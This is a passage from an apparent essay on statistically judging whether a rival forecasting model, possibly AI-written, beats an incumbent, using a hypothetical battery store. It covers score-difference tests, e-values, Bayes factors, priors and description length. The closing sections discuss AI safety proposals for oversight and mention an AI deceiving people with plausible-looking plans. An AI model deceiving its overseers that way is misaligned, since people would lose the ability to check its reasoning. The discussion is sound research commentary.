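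*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes how to recover a forecaster's set of probabilities by finding all the single forecasts they would accept under a strictly proper score. Which forecasts they accept depends on how they make decisions. Someone who thinks the chance is either 0.01 or 0.06 might accept only those two values, or also every value between them. With a worst-case rule and a squared-error score, they would accept only 0.06. This method reveals what a forecaster believes, but the judge also needs to know how well those beliefs fit the record.

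The simplest test for the contest is probably whether the rival contradicts the cautious range. B's probabilities of 0.01 and 0.06 are both inside that range, so a win for B would show only that the caution is unnecessary in cool hours. Adopting B would also remove the margin that protects against whatever B leaves out. A rival that put the probability in hot hours at 0.09 would contradict the range. The judge could then score that rival on the hot hours against a constant 0.06, the closest value in the range. If the rival wins, it also beats every other fixed probability in the range, which is evidence that the upper limit is too low.

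## Testing which model predicts better on held-out data

Once both programs are frozen, the judge can compare them hour by hour. The score difference for an hour is B's log score minus A's, and B's lead is the sum of these differences.

In a hot hour, B still gains 1.10 nats if a battery overheats and loses 0.042 if none does. In a cool hour, it loses 0.69 if one overheats and gains 0.010 if none does. If B is true, it gains an average of 0.0078 nats an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.137.

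Over n hours, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the hourly score differences divided by √n, and the standard error of the total lead is that standard deviation times √n. Over 1,000 hours, B's expected lead is 7.8 nats, with a standard error of 4.3. The judge gets this paired standard error by subtracting one model's score from the other's within each hour before measuring the variation. Pairing removes much of the noise because a rare event lowers both models' scores. A judge who treated the two totals as independent would calculate a standard error of 23.5 nats.

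### How often a correct critic wins

An expected lead of 7.8 nats is only about 1.8 standard errors. Suppose the judge rewards the critic only if the lead exceeds two standard errors. A rival no better than A would pass this test about 2% of the time. Even though B is exactly right, its critic would get no reward 57% of the time. The table uses a normal approximation.

| Held-out hours | Expected overheating events | Expected lead (nats) | Standard error (nats) | Chance that B passes |
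|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 43% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 39.2 | 9.7 | 98% |

The number of accidents matters more than the number of hours. If 12 of the 20 battery overheating accidents in 1,000 hours happen in hot hours, B leads by 1.8 standard errors and fails the test, so the critic isn't paid. If 13 do, B leads by 2.2 standard errors and passes, so the critic is paid.

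A critic could also exploit a test based only on standard errors by submitting a blend of 99% A's forecast and 1% B's. Over 1,000 hours, this blend should lead A by only 0.2 nats, but that is 2.9 standard errors, because blending shrinks the hourly swings in the score difference even more than it shrinks the lead. So the judge should also set a minimum lead in nats.

### When accidents come in clusters

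These standard errors assume that the differences in separate hours are uncorrelated. Diebold and Mariano published the usual remedy in 1995. Their statistic, in the notation of *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), is the average difference divided by √(LRV/n), where LRV is the long-run variance:

LRV = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_K)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k hours apart. If the covariances are zero, this is the ordinary test. Positive covariances make the standard error larger.

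At the battery store, hot and cool spells as long as those in the hidden-state example raise the standard error over 1,000 hours only from 4.3 to 4.5 nats. Repeated log entries raise it more. If every overheating episode lasts three hours and appears as three events, the 20 events come from about seven episodes. The standard error then rises to about 7.5 nats, so B's expected lead is barely one standard error.

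Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) applies the test to seven-day forecasts for Italy. The forecast periods overlap from one day to the next, so the variance estimate includes covariances at lags of up to six days. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that with small samples and forecasts several steps ahead, the estimated variance is frequently negative, which leaves the judge without a usable standard error.

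### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2015) warns that Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, not models. Researchers often compare models by hiding part of an old record and having the models "forecast" it. Diebold argues that comparisons using the whole record are simpler and more compelling. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) commented that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because such data are scarce.

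Freezing the programs addresses part of Diebold's warning, because two frozen programs are two sources of forecasts. But B's win then supports only the submitted version, with its particular numbers, not every model that includes temperature. Using the whole record would be risky here, because an AI critic may have searched it for ideas, as with the Tuesday model.

A model can also be closer to the truth and still predict worse. Suppose half the hours are windy, and the chance of overheating is really 0.021 in windy hours and 0.019 in calm ones. A model with exactly those chances would beat A by about 0.00003 nats an hour. But the critic has to estimate them from the data, and estimating one extra number from 700 hours worsens the model's predictions by roughly 0.0007 nats an hour, so the wind model should lose to A even though the chance of overheating does depend on wind.

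*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) develops tests for this situation. The tests allow for models that are wrong and count estimation error as part of a forecasting method's performance. They can also check whether one model's lead depends on something known in advance. B's expected lead is 0.027 nats in a hot hour but only 0.003 in a cool one, so an operator who distrusted B for other reasons could use it only in hot hours.

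### When one model contains the other

A is nested in B, because B becomes A with an adjustable chance when hot and cool hours have equal chances. If the judge keeps refitting both models as data arrive and temperature has no effect, the fitted models become more alike, and the differences between their scores shrink towards zero. The standard error shrinks too, so the ratio of the average difference to its standard error need not follow the normal distribution that the usual test assumes.

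*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) corrects the Diebold–Mariano statistic by adding a small random disturbance to both its numerator and its denominator. Giacomini and White instead refit the models on a moving window of fixed length, so that estimation error never disappears. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that, with such a window, their null hypothesis of equal accuracy can never be true.

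Fixing the parameters avoids most of this. If A always forecasts 0.02 and B forecasts 0.06 or 0.01, their scores will keep differing no matter how long the test runs. The problem returns if the judge lets the programs keep learning during the test.

### Does the incumbent still add anything?

A rival can beat the incumbent and still predict less well than a blend of the two. Suppose a critic notices the effect of temperature but exaggerates it, and submits a rival that gives overheating a chance of 0.10 in hot hours and 0.01 in cool ones. If the true chances are 0.06 and 0.01, this rival beats A by 0.0058 nats an hour. But a blend of 61% the rival's forecast and 39% A's would beat A by 0.0072, because A's forecast is 0.02 whatever the temperature, which pulls the rival's exaggerated forecast for hot hours back towards the truth.

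Statisticians say that one forecast encompasses another if combining the two predicts no better than the first alone. To check this, the judge finds the best-scoring blend of the two forecasts and tests whether the incumbent's weight in it differs from zero. If B is true, the best long-run weight for A is zero. Harvey and colleagues also cover Diebold–Mariano-type tests for this purpose, which carry the same risk of a negative variance estimate.

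Testing whether the rival encompasses the incumbent tells the operator more than knowing that the rival predicted better. If the rival encompasses the incumbent, the operator loses no predictive accuracy by dropping the incumbent. If it doesn't, either the rival has badly chosen numbers or the incumbent contains something the rival lacks, and someone should find out which. The weight in the combined forecast needs its own standard error, and 20 accidents are too few to estimate it very precisely.

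### Which hours to hold out

The judge should hold out the last 300 hours of the log, not 300 hours picked at random. If an overheating episode lasts three hours, a random split may put its first and third hours in the data used to build the models and its second in the test. A rival could then score well by recognising the episode. Splitting by time prevents this unless an episode straddles the dividing line, and leaving a short gap between the two parts covers that case.

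But 300 hours is less than two weeks, and the weather might be cool throughout. B's expected lead would then be only 0.9 nats, less than one standard error. The judge needs a held-out period with enough hot hours, even if that means waiting for summer.

Cross-validation, which Li and colleagues used to score CriticAL's revisions, gives a less reliable standard error than separate test data, though it seems to avoid the wait by using every hour for both fitting and testing. Each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others, so the score differences are not independent, and no formula gives an unbiased estimate of their variance in every case.

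In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) measured the problem with simulated data. They drew 2,000 datasets for each setting, with 16 to 1,024 observations in each dataset, and compared the cross-validation estimates with the models' actual performance on new data. The standard error of the estimated difference in performance was usually too small when the dataset was small or the models made similar predictions. An extreme outlier could also bias the estimated difference.

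More data does not always help. When one model is nested in the other and the extra variable has no effect, the distribution of errors can stay lopsided however large the dataset grows. Sivula and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong one of two such similar models reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. The mistake matters more in a contest, where the judge might reward a critic for an improvement that doesn't exist.

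They advise particular caution with fewer than about 100 observations. A log of 1,000 hours with only 20 accidents probably behaves more like a small dataset. For time series, they point to leave-future-out cross-validation, in which each model predicts an observation using only earlier ones. The uncertainty of that method needs further study.

### Betting against the incumbent

All the tests so far assume that the judge looks at the result once, at a time fixed in advance. But data for new hours keep arriving, and the critic will want payment as soon as the lead looks large enough. Checking the result repeatedly raises the false alarm rate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of 200 fair coin tosses and tested each run after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% wrongly classified the coin as biased in 16.5% of the runs.

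Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, describes a kind of test that can be checked at any time. Someone who claims that a model is true should be willing to sell bets at the prices it implies. The critic starts with $1 and stakes all of it every hour on B's forecast. The hour's outcome multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability B gave to that outcome divided by the probability A gave to it:

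- In a hot hour, the money triples if a battery overheats and shrinks by 4.1% if none does.
- In a cool hour, it halves if a battery overheats and grows by 1.0% if none does.

If A is true, these bets are fair. In a hot hour, for example, the expected multiple is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 ≈ 1. The critic's expected wealth therefore stays at $1 however long the betting lasts.

This makes the critic's wealth an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, if A is true, the chance that the critic's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a critic who stopped betting at $20 would have an expected wealth of more than $1. The judge can check after every hour and reject A as soon as the critic has $20. In the coin simulation, a test of this kind raised a false alarm in 3.1% of runs.

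As Shafer points out, an ordinary test at the 5% level is also a bet, one that pays either $20 or nothing. A p-value is harder to interpret as a bet because it corresponds to the stake the tester would have chosen after seeing the outcome. The critic has to fix B before the outcome, as the freezing rule already requires.

Shafer also explains why a critic who believes B should bet according to B. The payoffs of successive bets multiply, so wealth grows fastest in the long run if each bet maximises the expected logarithm of its payoff. A payoff equal to the likelihood ratio maximises this expectation under B. The logarithm of the critic's wealth is B's lead in nats. For two models with fixed parameters, the likelihood ratio is also their Bayes factor.

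### Is A false, or is B better?

After 1,000 hours with 12 events in hot hours and 8 in cool ones, the critic's dollar has grown to about $2,550, which is overwhelming evidence against A. But B's lead on the same data was only 1.8 standard errors, too small to earn the payment.

The two results concern different hypotheses. If A were exactly true, B would be expected to trail by 6.9 nats over 1,000 hours, so its lead of 7.8 nats is very surprising. But the lead could still be luck if the two models predict equally well, since the expected difference would then be zero.

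A can be false even if B predicts no better. Suppose the chance of overheating is really about 0.039 in hot hours and 0.015 in cool ones. Then A understates the effect of heat, B overstates it, and their expected scores are equal. The logarithm of the critic's wealth has no average drift, but it fluctuates randomly and will eventually pass any fixed level. A critic who continued long enough would therefore reach $20 and refute A with a model that predicts no better.

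Showing that A is false also takes less time than showing that B predicts better. If B is true, the logarithm of the critic's wealth grows by an average of 0.0078 an hour, so it should reach ln 20, or 3.0, after about 380 hours. (*Betting on Bets* (2026) uses the term e-power for the expected logarithm of an e-value when the alternative is true.) A single one-sided test at the 5% level shows that B predicts better only if B leads by at least 1.645 standard errors, and B has an even chance of such a lead after about 820 hours.

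A judge who wants to ask the harder question and check at any time has to wait longer still. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a betting process that multiplies the stake by 1 + λd after each observation, where d is the observed difference and λ sets the size of the bet. Applied to the score differences, this process tests the hypothesis that B has no expected advantage in any hour. With λ at its best value of about 0.5, the stake should reach 20 after about 1,600 hours.

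Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that a forecaster is sometimes better, not that they are better on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) describes a forecaster who scores 0.1 points better than another every Sunday and 1 point worse on every other day. A good test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, though nobody should prefer their forecasts. Choe and Ramdas therefore constructed an e-value for the average difference up to each point in time. It works however the weather or the models change, provided the score differences stay within known limits. At its best setting, it would take about 2,900 hours at the battery store.

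| Question | When the judge may check | Approximate hours needed if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Is A exactly true? | At any time | 380 |
| Does B predict better on average? | Once, at a fixed time | 820 |
| Does B ever have an expected advantage? | At any time | 1,600 |
| Does B predict better on average, even if conditions change? | At any time | 2,900 |

The wait depends heavily on the known limit on the score differences. The figure of 2,900 hours assumes the judge knows that A and B never differ by more than 1.10 nats in an hour. If the judge knew only that the difference could not exceed 6.9 nats, the wait would be about 7,900 hours. In general, log scores have no limit. Choe and Ramdas suggest cutting off very low probabilities at a small fixed value, but then the score no longer strictly rewards honest forecasts. They also give a rescaled version for yes-or-no outcomes.

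For most contests, a few test dates fixed in advance are probably better than continuous checking. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that a test designed for such a schedule can have more power than one that allows checking at any time. Continuous checking makes more sense when the operator might need to switch off a dangerous controller quickly. In that case, evidence that A is false may be enough to justify switching it off, even before anyone knows whether B is better.

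### Refitting the incumbent

A rival can also beat A without containing any new idea. If the store's overall chance of overheating has risen from 0.02 to 0.03, a model that always forecasts 0.03 will beat A. A critic who claims that temperature matters should have to supply a model that beats every constant forecast, not only 0.02.

Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) introduced in *Universal Inference*, is a test for such families of models. It has four steps:

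1. The judge divides the data into two parts.
2. The critic fits the rival on one part.
3. On the other part, the judge adjusts the incumbent's parameters to fit as well as possible, while the rival stays fixed.
4. The judge divides the rival's likelihood on that second part by the refitted incumbent's, and rejects the whole incumbent family if the ratio is at least 20.

The incumbent has an advantage because it is refitted to the test data. If the true chance is constant, the refitted incumbent fits those data at least as well as the true chance does. The ratio is therefore no larger than the payoff of a fair bet against the true chance, so it is also an e-value, and the 1-in-20 bound holds. The test needs none of the usual assumptions about large samples or well-behaved models.

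At the battery store, the critic fits B on the first 700 hours and gets an event chance of 0.057 for hot hours and 0.011 for cool ones. Suppose the last 300 hours contain four events in hot hours and two in cool ones. The best constant chance for those hours is 6/300, or 0.02. The ratio of B's likelihood to that of this constant-chance model is about 21, just enough to reject every constant-chance model. If three events had occurred in hot hours and three in cool ones, the ratio would be only 3.7.

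Universal inference applies more widely than the ordinary likelihood ratio test but has lower power. Where both tests work, *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) puts the typical loss of efficiency at a factor of about 2 to 4, and offers a randomised version with more power. Power also depends on how the data are split. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports simulations in which the best split approaches half and half when the number of tested parameters is fixed.

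Refitting a constant probability takes one division, but refitting a large AI-written program may be very hard. Wasserman and colleagues show that the test remains valid, though more conservative, if it uses an upper bound on the incumbent's best likelihood in place of the exact value. The incumbent's builders also have to state beforehand which numbers the judge may adjust. If they could change the code too, they could add temperature to A and call the result a refit.

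### Following forecasters over time

Choe and Ramdas also provide confidence sequences, which give a range for the average score difference after every observation. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true average. Confidence sequences suit the contest better than a rejection alone because they show how large the rival's advantage might be.

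They tried the method on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. Their squared-error analysis favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onwards. Every baseball game produces a useful result, whereas most of the battery store's hours are uneventful.

Later work extends these methods to more complicated contests. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, handle several models at once. Instead of naming a winner, their method keeps a set that contains the best models with a chosen level of confidence, however often the judge looks. If several critics submit rivals, the judge can keep all those that the data have not yet ruled out. (Paying the best of many critics raises a separate problem of selection.)

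When forecasts overlap in time, the judge can't simply multiply the results of the critic's bets. If both models predict every hour whether a battery will overheat in the next 24 hours, the critic has to place the second bet before the first is settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) deals with the same problem in tests of whether a forecaster's stated probabilities are reliable. Valid corrections exist, but they can greatly reduce the test's statistical power. For a store with few accidents, it is better to score forecasts that cover only the next hour, so that each bet is settled before the next begins.

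## Bayes factors and the choice of prior

The 1,000-hour record, with 12 overheating events in hot hours and 8 in cool ones, is about 2,550 times as probable under B as under A, so the critic's dollar grew to about $2,550. This calculation uses a single fixed value for each of B's two probabilities. But a critic may be confident that heat matters without knowing how much, and may want to submit a range of values for each probability instead. Bayesian statistics has a standard way to score such a model, though the score depends heavily on the range.

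### Averaging over unknown numbers

The critic describes the uncertainty with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's unknown numbers (its parameters) before any data arrive. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model M gives to the data D after averaging over its parameters w, weighted by their prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods on the same data. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, explain that it converts the odds before the data into the odds after them:

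posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If the judge expects only one complaint in a thousand to be right, the prior odds on B are 1 to 999. A Bayes factor of 2,550 then raises the probability of B to 72%, assuming either A or B is true.

### A sum of forecasts

The marginal likelihood is also a record of forecasts. The probability of two hours' outcomes is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule to every hour and taking logarithms gives

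ln p(D | M) = ln p(D₁ | M) + ln p(D₂ | D₁, M) + … + ln p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁, M)

Each term is the log score of a forecast one hour ahead, from a model that has updated its prior on all the earlier hours. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the total log score of a forecaster who starts with only the prior and updates it after each hour. This connects Bayes factors to the statistician Philip Dawid's 1984 proposal to judge models by their successive forecasts, known as the "prequential" (predictive sequential) approach. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) cites Dawid for the principle that, other things being equal, the better model is the one that better predicts what happens.

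The early forecasts can be very poor. Suppose the critic uses a flat prior, which treats every chance of overheating from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k overheating events in n hours, the model gives overheating in the next hour a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The flat prior therefore commits the critic to a 50% forecast for the first hour, which no engineer would have made. If there is no overheating in the first 49 cool hours, this model scores −3.9 nats and A scores −1.0.

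### How flexible models are penalised

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives an approximation that shows the size of this penalty. The marginal likelihood is roughly the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameters multiplied by the Occam factor, which is the width of the posterior (the distribution after seeing the data) divided by the width of the prior.

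With flat priors on B's two probabilities, each prior has width 1. The record narrows these to bands about 0.042 wide for hot hours and 0.0088 wide for cool ones. The product of these widths, about 0.00037, is the Occam factor, and it almost exactly cancels B's lead of 2,550 to 1. If A also has an adjustable probability with a flat prior, A is also penalized, by a factor of about 90, and B is ahead again.

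| Prior on B's two probabilities | Prior on A's probability | Bayes factor for B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.06 and 0.01 | Fixed at 0.02 | 2,550 |
| Flat from 0 to 0.1 | Fixed at 0.02 | 93 |
| Flat from 0 to 1 | Fixed at 0.02 | 1 |
| Flat from 0 to 1 | Flat from 0 to 1 | 86 |

On Kass and Raftery's scale, a factor of 1 to 3 is worth no more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything higher is very strong. Depending on the priors, the same 1,000 hours therefore give very strong, strong or no evidence worth mentioning for B. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method from the 1930s, proposed an earlier scale on which a factor above 100 is decisive. The cut-offs on both scales are conventions that reflect a judgement of how impressive certain odds are. They don't take into account how serious a mistake would be or whether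 the priors are sensible.

The penalty can be useful. The Tuesday model beat A on the first 700 hours, even under leave-one-out scoring. With flat priors on both models, however, the Bayes factor correctly favours a constant chance without using any held-out data, though only by 2.5 to 1. A Bayes factor can also count as evidence for a constant chance, whereas an ordinary significance test could at best have failed to reject it.

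### The Lindley–Bartlett problem

In the third row of the table, the Bayes factor favours neither model, but an ordinary likelihood-ratio test on the same record rejects A's fixed 0.02 with a p-value of about 0.0004. Dennis Lindley drew attention to this kind of conflict in 1957, and M. S. Bartlett pointed out that the result depends on how wide the prior is. A wide enough prior can make the Bayes factor favour the simpler model by any amount.

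*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that has a normal prior with centre 0 and scale 10, and whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. The prior is already essentially flat over that range, so increasing its scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly affects the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. This effect is limited for the probabilities at the battery store because they can't go above 1, but a parameter measured in watts has no such limit.

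A vague prior on the rival model's parameters favours an incumbent whose parameters are fixed, even though the prior may look modest, so deciding who sets the priors is important.

### Who may set the rival's prior

The critic should probably set the prior on the rival's parameters. Because the log marginal likelihood is a sum of log scores, critics expect to do best by stating the prior they actually believe. A falsely precise prior is risky. A critic who was right about heat, but fixed the chance of overheating at 0.15 in hot hours and 0.01 in cool ones, would get a Bayes factor of about 0.9 on this record, no better than with flat priors.

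But the critic mustn't set the incumbent's prior, because replacing A's fixed 0.02 with a flat prior would multiply the Bayes factor by 90 without improving the rival. The incumbent's builders should set that prior, and both sides should freeze their priors along with their programs.

The freeze matters because B's two probabilities happen to match the record exactly, at 12 in 200 and 8 in 800. No prior on them could have given a Bayes factor above 2,550. If the critic fixed them in advance, this is an impressive success, but anyone could have read them off the record afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a prior concentrated on an overfitted solution gets a high marginal likelihood. An extreme case is a model that lists the 20 hours when a battery overheated and predicts exactly those. It beats A by 98 nats and is worthless for the next hour. (Charging the rival for the length of its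 program would make that list expensive.)

### Forgetting the early forecasts

Even with an honestly chosen prior, a Bayes factor can rank models wrongly if the operator cares about future predictions. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas a model's user wants to know how well it will predict after learning from those data. A model with a vague prior may predict poorly at first but learn quickly and end up predicting better than its rival.

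In one of their experiments, they generated 100 observations from a sum of nine sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They compared a nine-wave model with a three-wave model too simple to fit the curve. The marginal likelihood was about 25 nats higher for the three-wave model, and with similar data it stayed higher until there were 297 observations. With a better prior, under which faster waves were expected to be smaller, the nine-wave model predicted well with both small and large samples.

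They also ranked 25 image-recognition networks. With a narrow prior, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As they widened the prior, this relationship reversed, even though the prior had little effect on accuracy. They estimated the marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation, which itself penalises networks with many parameters and so may account for some of the reversal.

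Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms from the sum of log scores. In the wave experiment, conditioning on 85 observations reversed the ranking, and the nine-wave model won by about 17 nats. At the battery store, the models could learn from the first 700 hours and be scored on the last 300. If hot hours had 8 events in the first part and 4 in the second, and cool hours had 6 and 2, the Bayes factors for B become much more alike:

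| Priors | All 1,000 hours | Last 300 hours only |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities fixed | 2,550 | 22 |
| B flat from 0 to 1, A fixed | 1 | 15 |
| Both flat from 0 to 1 | 86 | 18 |

A drawback of the conditional version is that most of the record no longer counts as evidence. It also does not prevent overfitting, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who tunes a model to raise this score is fitting the withheld observations.

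They defend the ordinary marginal likelihood's sensitivity to the prior, because the marginal likelihood is meant to test the prior. Their example is general relativity, which made a precise prediction about Mercury's orbit and deserves more credit than theories that could have fitted many different orbits. This defence is fair, since a critic who predicts 0.06 before seeing any data has shown more knowledge than one who learns it from 700 hours of data. But the operator only needs good predictions from now on, so the conditional marginal likelihood is the better basis for replacing A.

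### When both models are wrong

Posterior odds also assume that one of the candidate models is true, a problem that more data can make worse. Biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees have long noticed suspiciously high probabilities for particular trees. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) offers an explanation. When the models are about equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one of them with great confidence and reject the others.

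The same thing can happen at the battery store, in the earlier case where A and B are both wrong but predict equally well. The random fluctuations in the logarithm of the Bayes factor grow with the square root of the number of hours. The chance that the factor exceeds 150 to 1 in favor of either model is about 20% after 1,000 hours and about 69% after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. By then, the judge would probably have "very strong" evidence for one of two equally good models, and which one would be random. The test of the average score difference avoids this because its standard error accounts for the fluctuations.

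*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) documents this overconfidence in prominent studies in economics and neuroscience. Oelrich and colleagues note that the posterior often concentrates on one model even when no model forecasts much better than the others, and that a moderate change in the sample can shift it to another model.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure. They simulated data in which the amount of noise varied, and fitted models that assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured increasingly poor models with more parameters, so the usual penalty for flexibility didn't protect against the error. To correct this, they raise the likelihood to a power, which they call the learning rate. With a learning rate of one half, a factor of 2,550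 becomes about 50.

Another remedy is to check how much the answer depends on the particular sample. *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) averages the posterior probabilities over many datasets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original. With even prior odds and fixed probabilities, the probability of B given the battery record is 99.96%. Averaging would lower it to about 96%, which seems more reasonable for a sample of 20 accidents.

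### Blending the models

If every candidate is wrong, the judge may not want to choose one. Bayesian model averaging blends the models' predictions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. With enough data, though, it puts all the weight on the single model closest to the truth. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the blend predict best, as measured by its leave-one-out log score. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.

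The exaggerated rival from the previous section, which assigns overheating a probability of 0.10 in hot hours, leads A by a total of 5.8 nats on average after 1,000 hours. A typical Bayes factor is then about 330, so with even prior odds model averaging gives the rival 99.7% of the weight. Stacking should instead converge on the better blend of 61% rival and 39% A.

Stacking has limits too, because a weighted average of models cannot reproduce every kind of truth, as Yoo (2018) points out in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. Suppose one model puts the chance of overheating at 0.06 in hot hours, and another puts it at 0.06 under heavy load. If the true chance is 0.18 when both conditions hold, no weighted average of the two can exceed 0.06. To predict 0.18, someone has to write a model that includes both variables. Yao and colleagues would ideally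 build a larger model like this too, and they regard stacking as a simpler tool for when that takes too much effort.

### An AI system that weighs theories

Two proposals in AI safety rely on priors over whole theories. One is the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which would explain and predict the world but pursue no goals in it. Its world model generates many theories and weights each by its prior multiplied by the probability the theory gives the data. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to state the theory in some chosen language, so a Bayes factor of 2,550 to 1 would make up for about 11 extra bits.

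The system answers a question by averaging over the theories, which Bengio and colleagues argue is safer than choosing one. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the average still includes a substantial risk of harm. The system could then block another AI's dangerous action before anyone has settled which theory is right.

Suppose such a system considers only A and B and gives them equal weight. In a hot hour, the average chance of overheating is 0.04, which is above the 0.03 limit, so the system would stop the battery controller. Any weight on B above 25% would have the same result. But if the prior odds on B were 1 to 999 and the Bayes factor were 86, B would get only 8% of the weight. The average would be 0.023, and the controller would keep running in hot hours at twice the permitted risk. Averaging therefore protects against a neglected theory only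 if the prior gives that theory enough weight.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language for stating theories an important question, and say it remains open whether Bayesian methods are even suitable. Nobody can do the Bayesian calculation exactly, because nobody can list all the theories. They suggest training neural networks to approximate it, but researchers have tried the methods only on theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

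*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes later work at LawZero, the organisation developing the system. One component generates hypotheses and arguments, and a separate, neutral one estimates how probable they are. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and has no goal of running an experiment to separate them. Someone else would have to collect the data that decides the contest. The work is still under way, so it provides no evidence yet that the weighting succeeds on realistic world models.

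### Letting people judge the prior

The other proposal, "learning the prior" by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replaces program length with human judgement. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes his complaint that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". A network may learn a pattern that fits its training data and is simple for a network, but that a person would find absurd.

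Beth Barnes set out a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which works roughly like this:

1. An AI system searches for a written account of how some part of the world works.
2. People, with AI help, judge how plausible the account is, which supplies the prior.
3. People, or an AI trained to imitate them, use the account to predict recorded outcomes. The probability they give to those outcomes supplies the likelihood.
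4. The system looks for the account with the best combination of the two, and people use it to predict new cases.

At the battery store, an engineer would find "heat raises the risk" far more plausible than "Tuesdays raise the risk". The first 700 hours favor the Tuesday model by about 8 to 1, so prior odds of 1 to 50 would be enough to reject it. A prior based on program length would barely distinguish the two models, because they are about equally long.

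Barnes wants people to be able to oversee AI systems. If people don't know what a system knows, it may be able to deceive them with plans that look good but have serious bad consequences. People have to make the predictions themselves using the written account, so the account must contain the knowledge that makes the predictions accurate. If the AI only had to attach an explanation to its own forecasts, it could give a plausible one that played no part in producing them.

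The idea remains a research proposal, and judging the prior is one of its main difficulties. An AI-written account might contain thousands of statements that are each believable alone but implausible together. People can't check every combination, so they would have to approximate. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Geoffrey Irving concluded that safety would then depend on either making the approximation good enough that whatever it misses fits within the safety margin, or restricting the AI system to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

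The battery contest could use a small part of this idea now. Before the judge opens the held-out data, engineers who don't work for either side could state their odds on the critic's claim. Those odds should be quite good for a claim as short as "heat raises the risk", but they would mean much less for a rival model of 4,000 lines.

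## Description length: charging the rival for its complexity

A long program can fit chance patterns more easily than a rule about hot weather can, and asking engineers for odds only roughly allows for this. The minimum description length (MDL) principle instead adds the length of the model to the length of the data when described using that model, and prefers the model with the smallest total.

### Why a probability model is also a code

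Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver, who already has the temperatures, which of the 1,000 hours had an overheating event. Sending one bit per hour would take 1,000 bits. If both know model A, they can agree to use shorter messages for records that A makes more probable. The ideal length is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability A gives to the record. Under A, an hour with overheating takes 5.6 bits and a quiet hour takes 0.03. The sender encodes the whole record at once, so rounding adds at most one bit in total. With 12 events in hot hours and 8 in cool ones, the message takes 141 bits under A and 130 under B. The difference of 11.3 bits equals B's lead of 7.8 nats.

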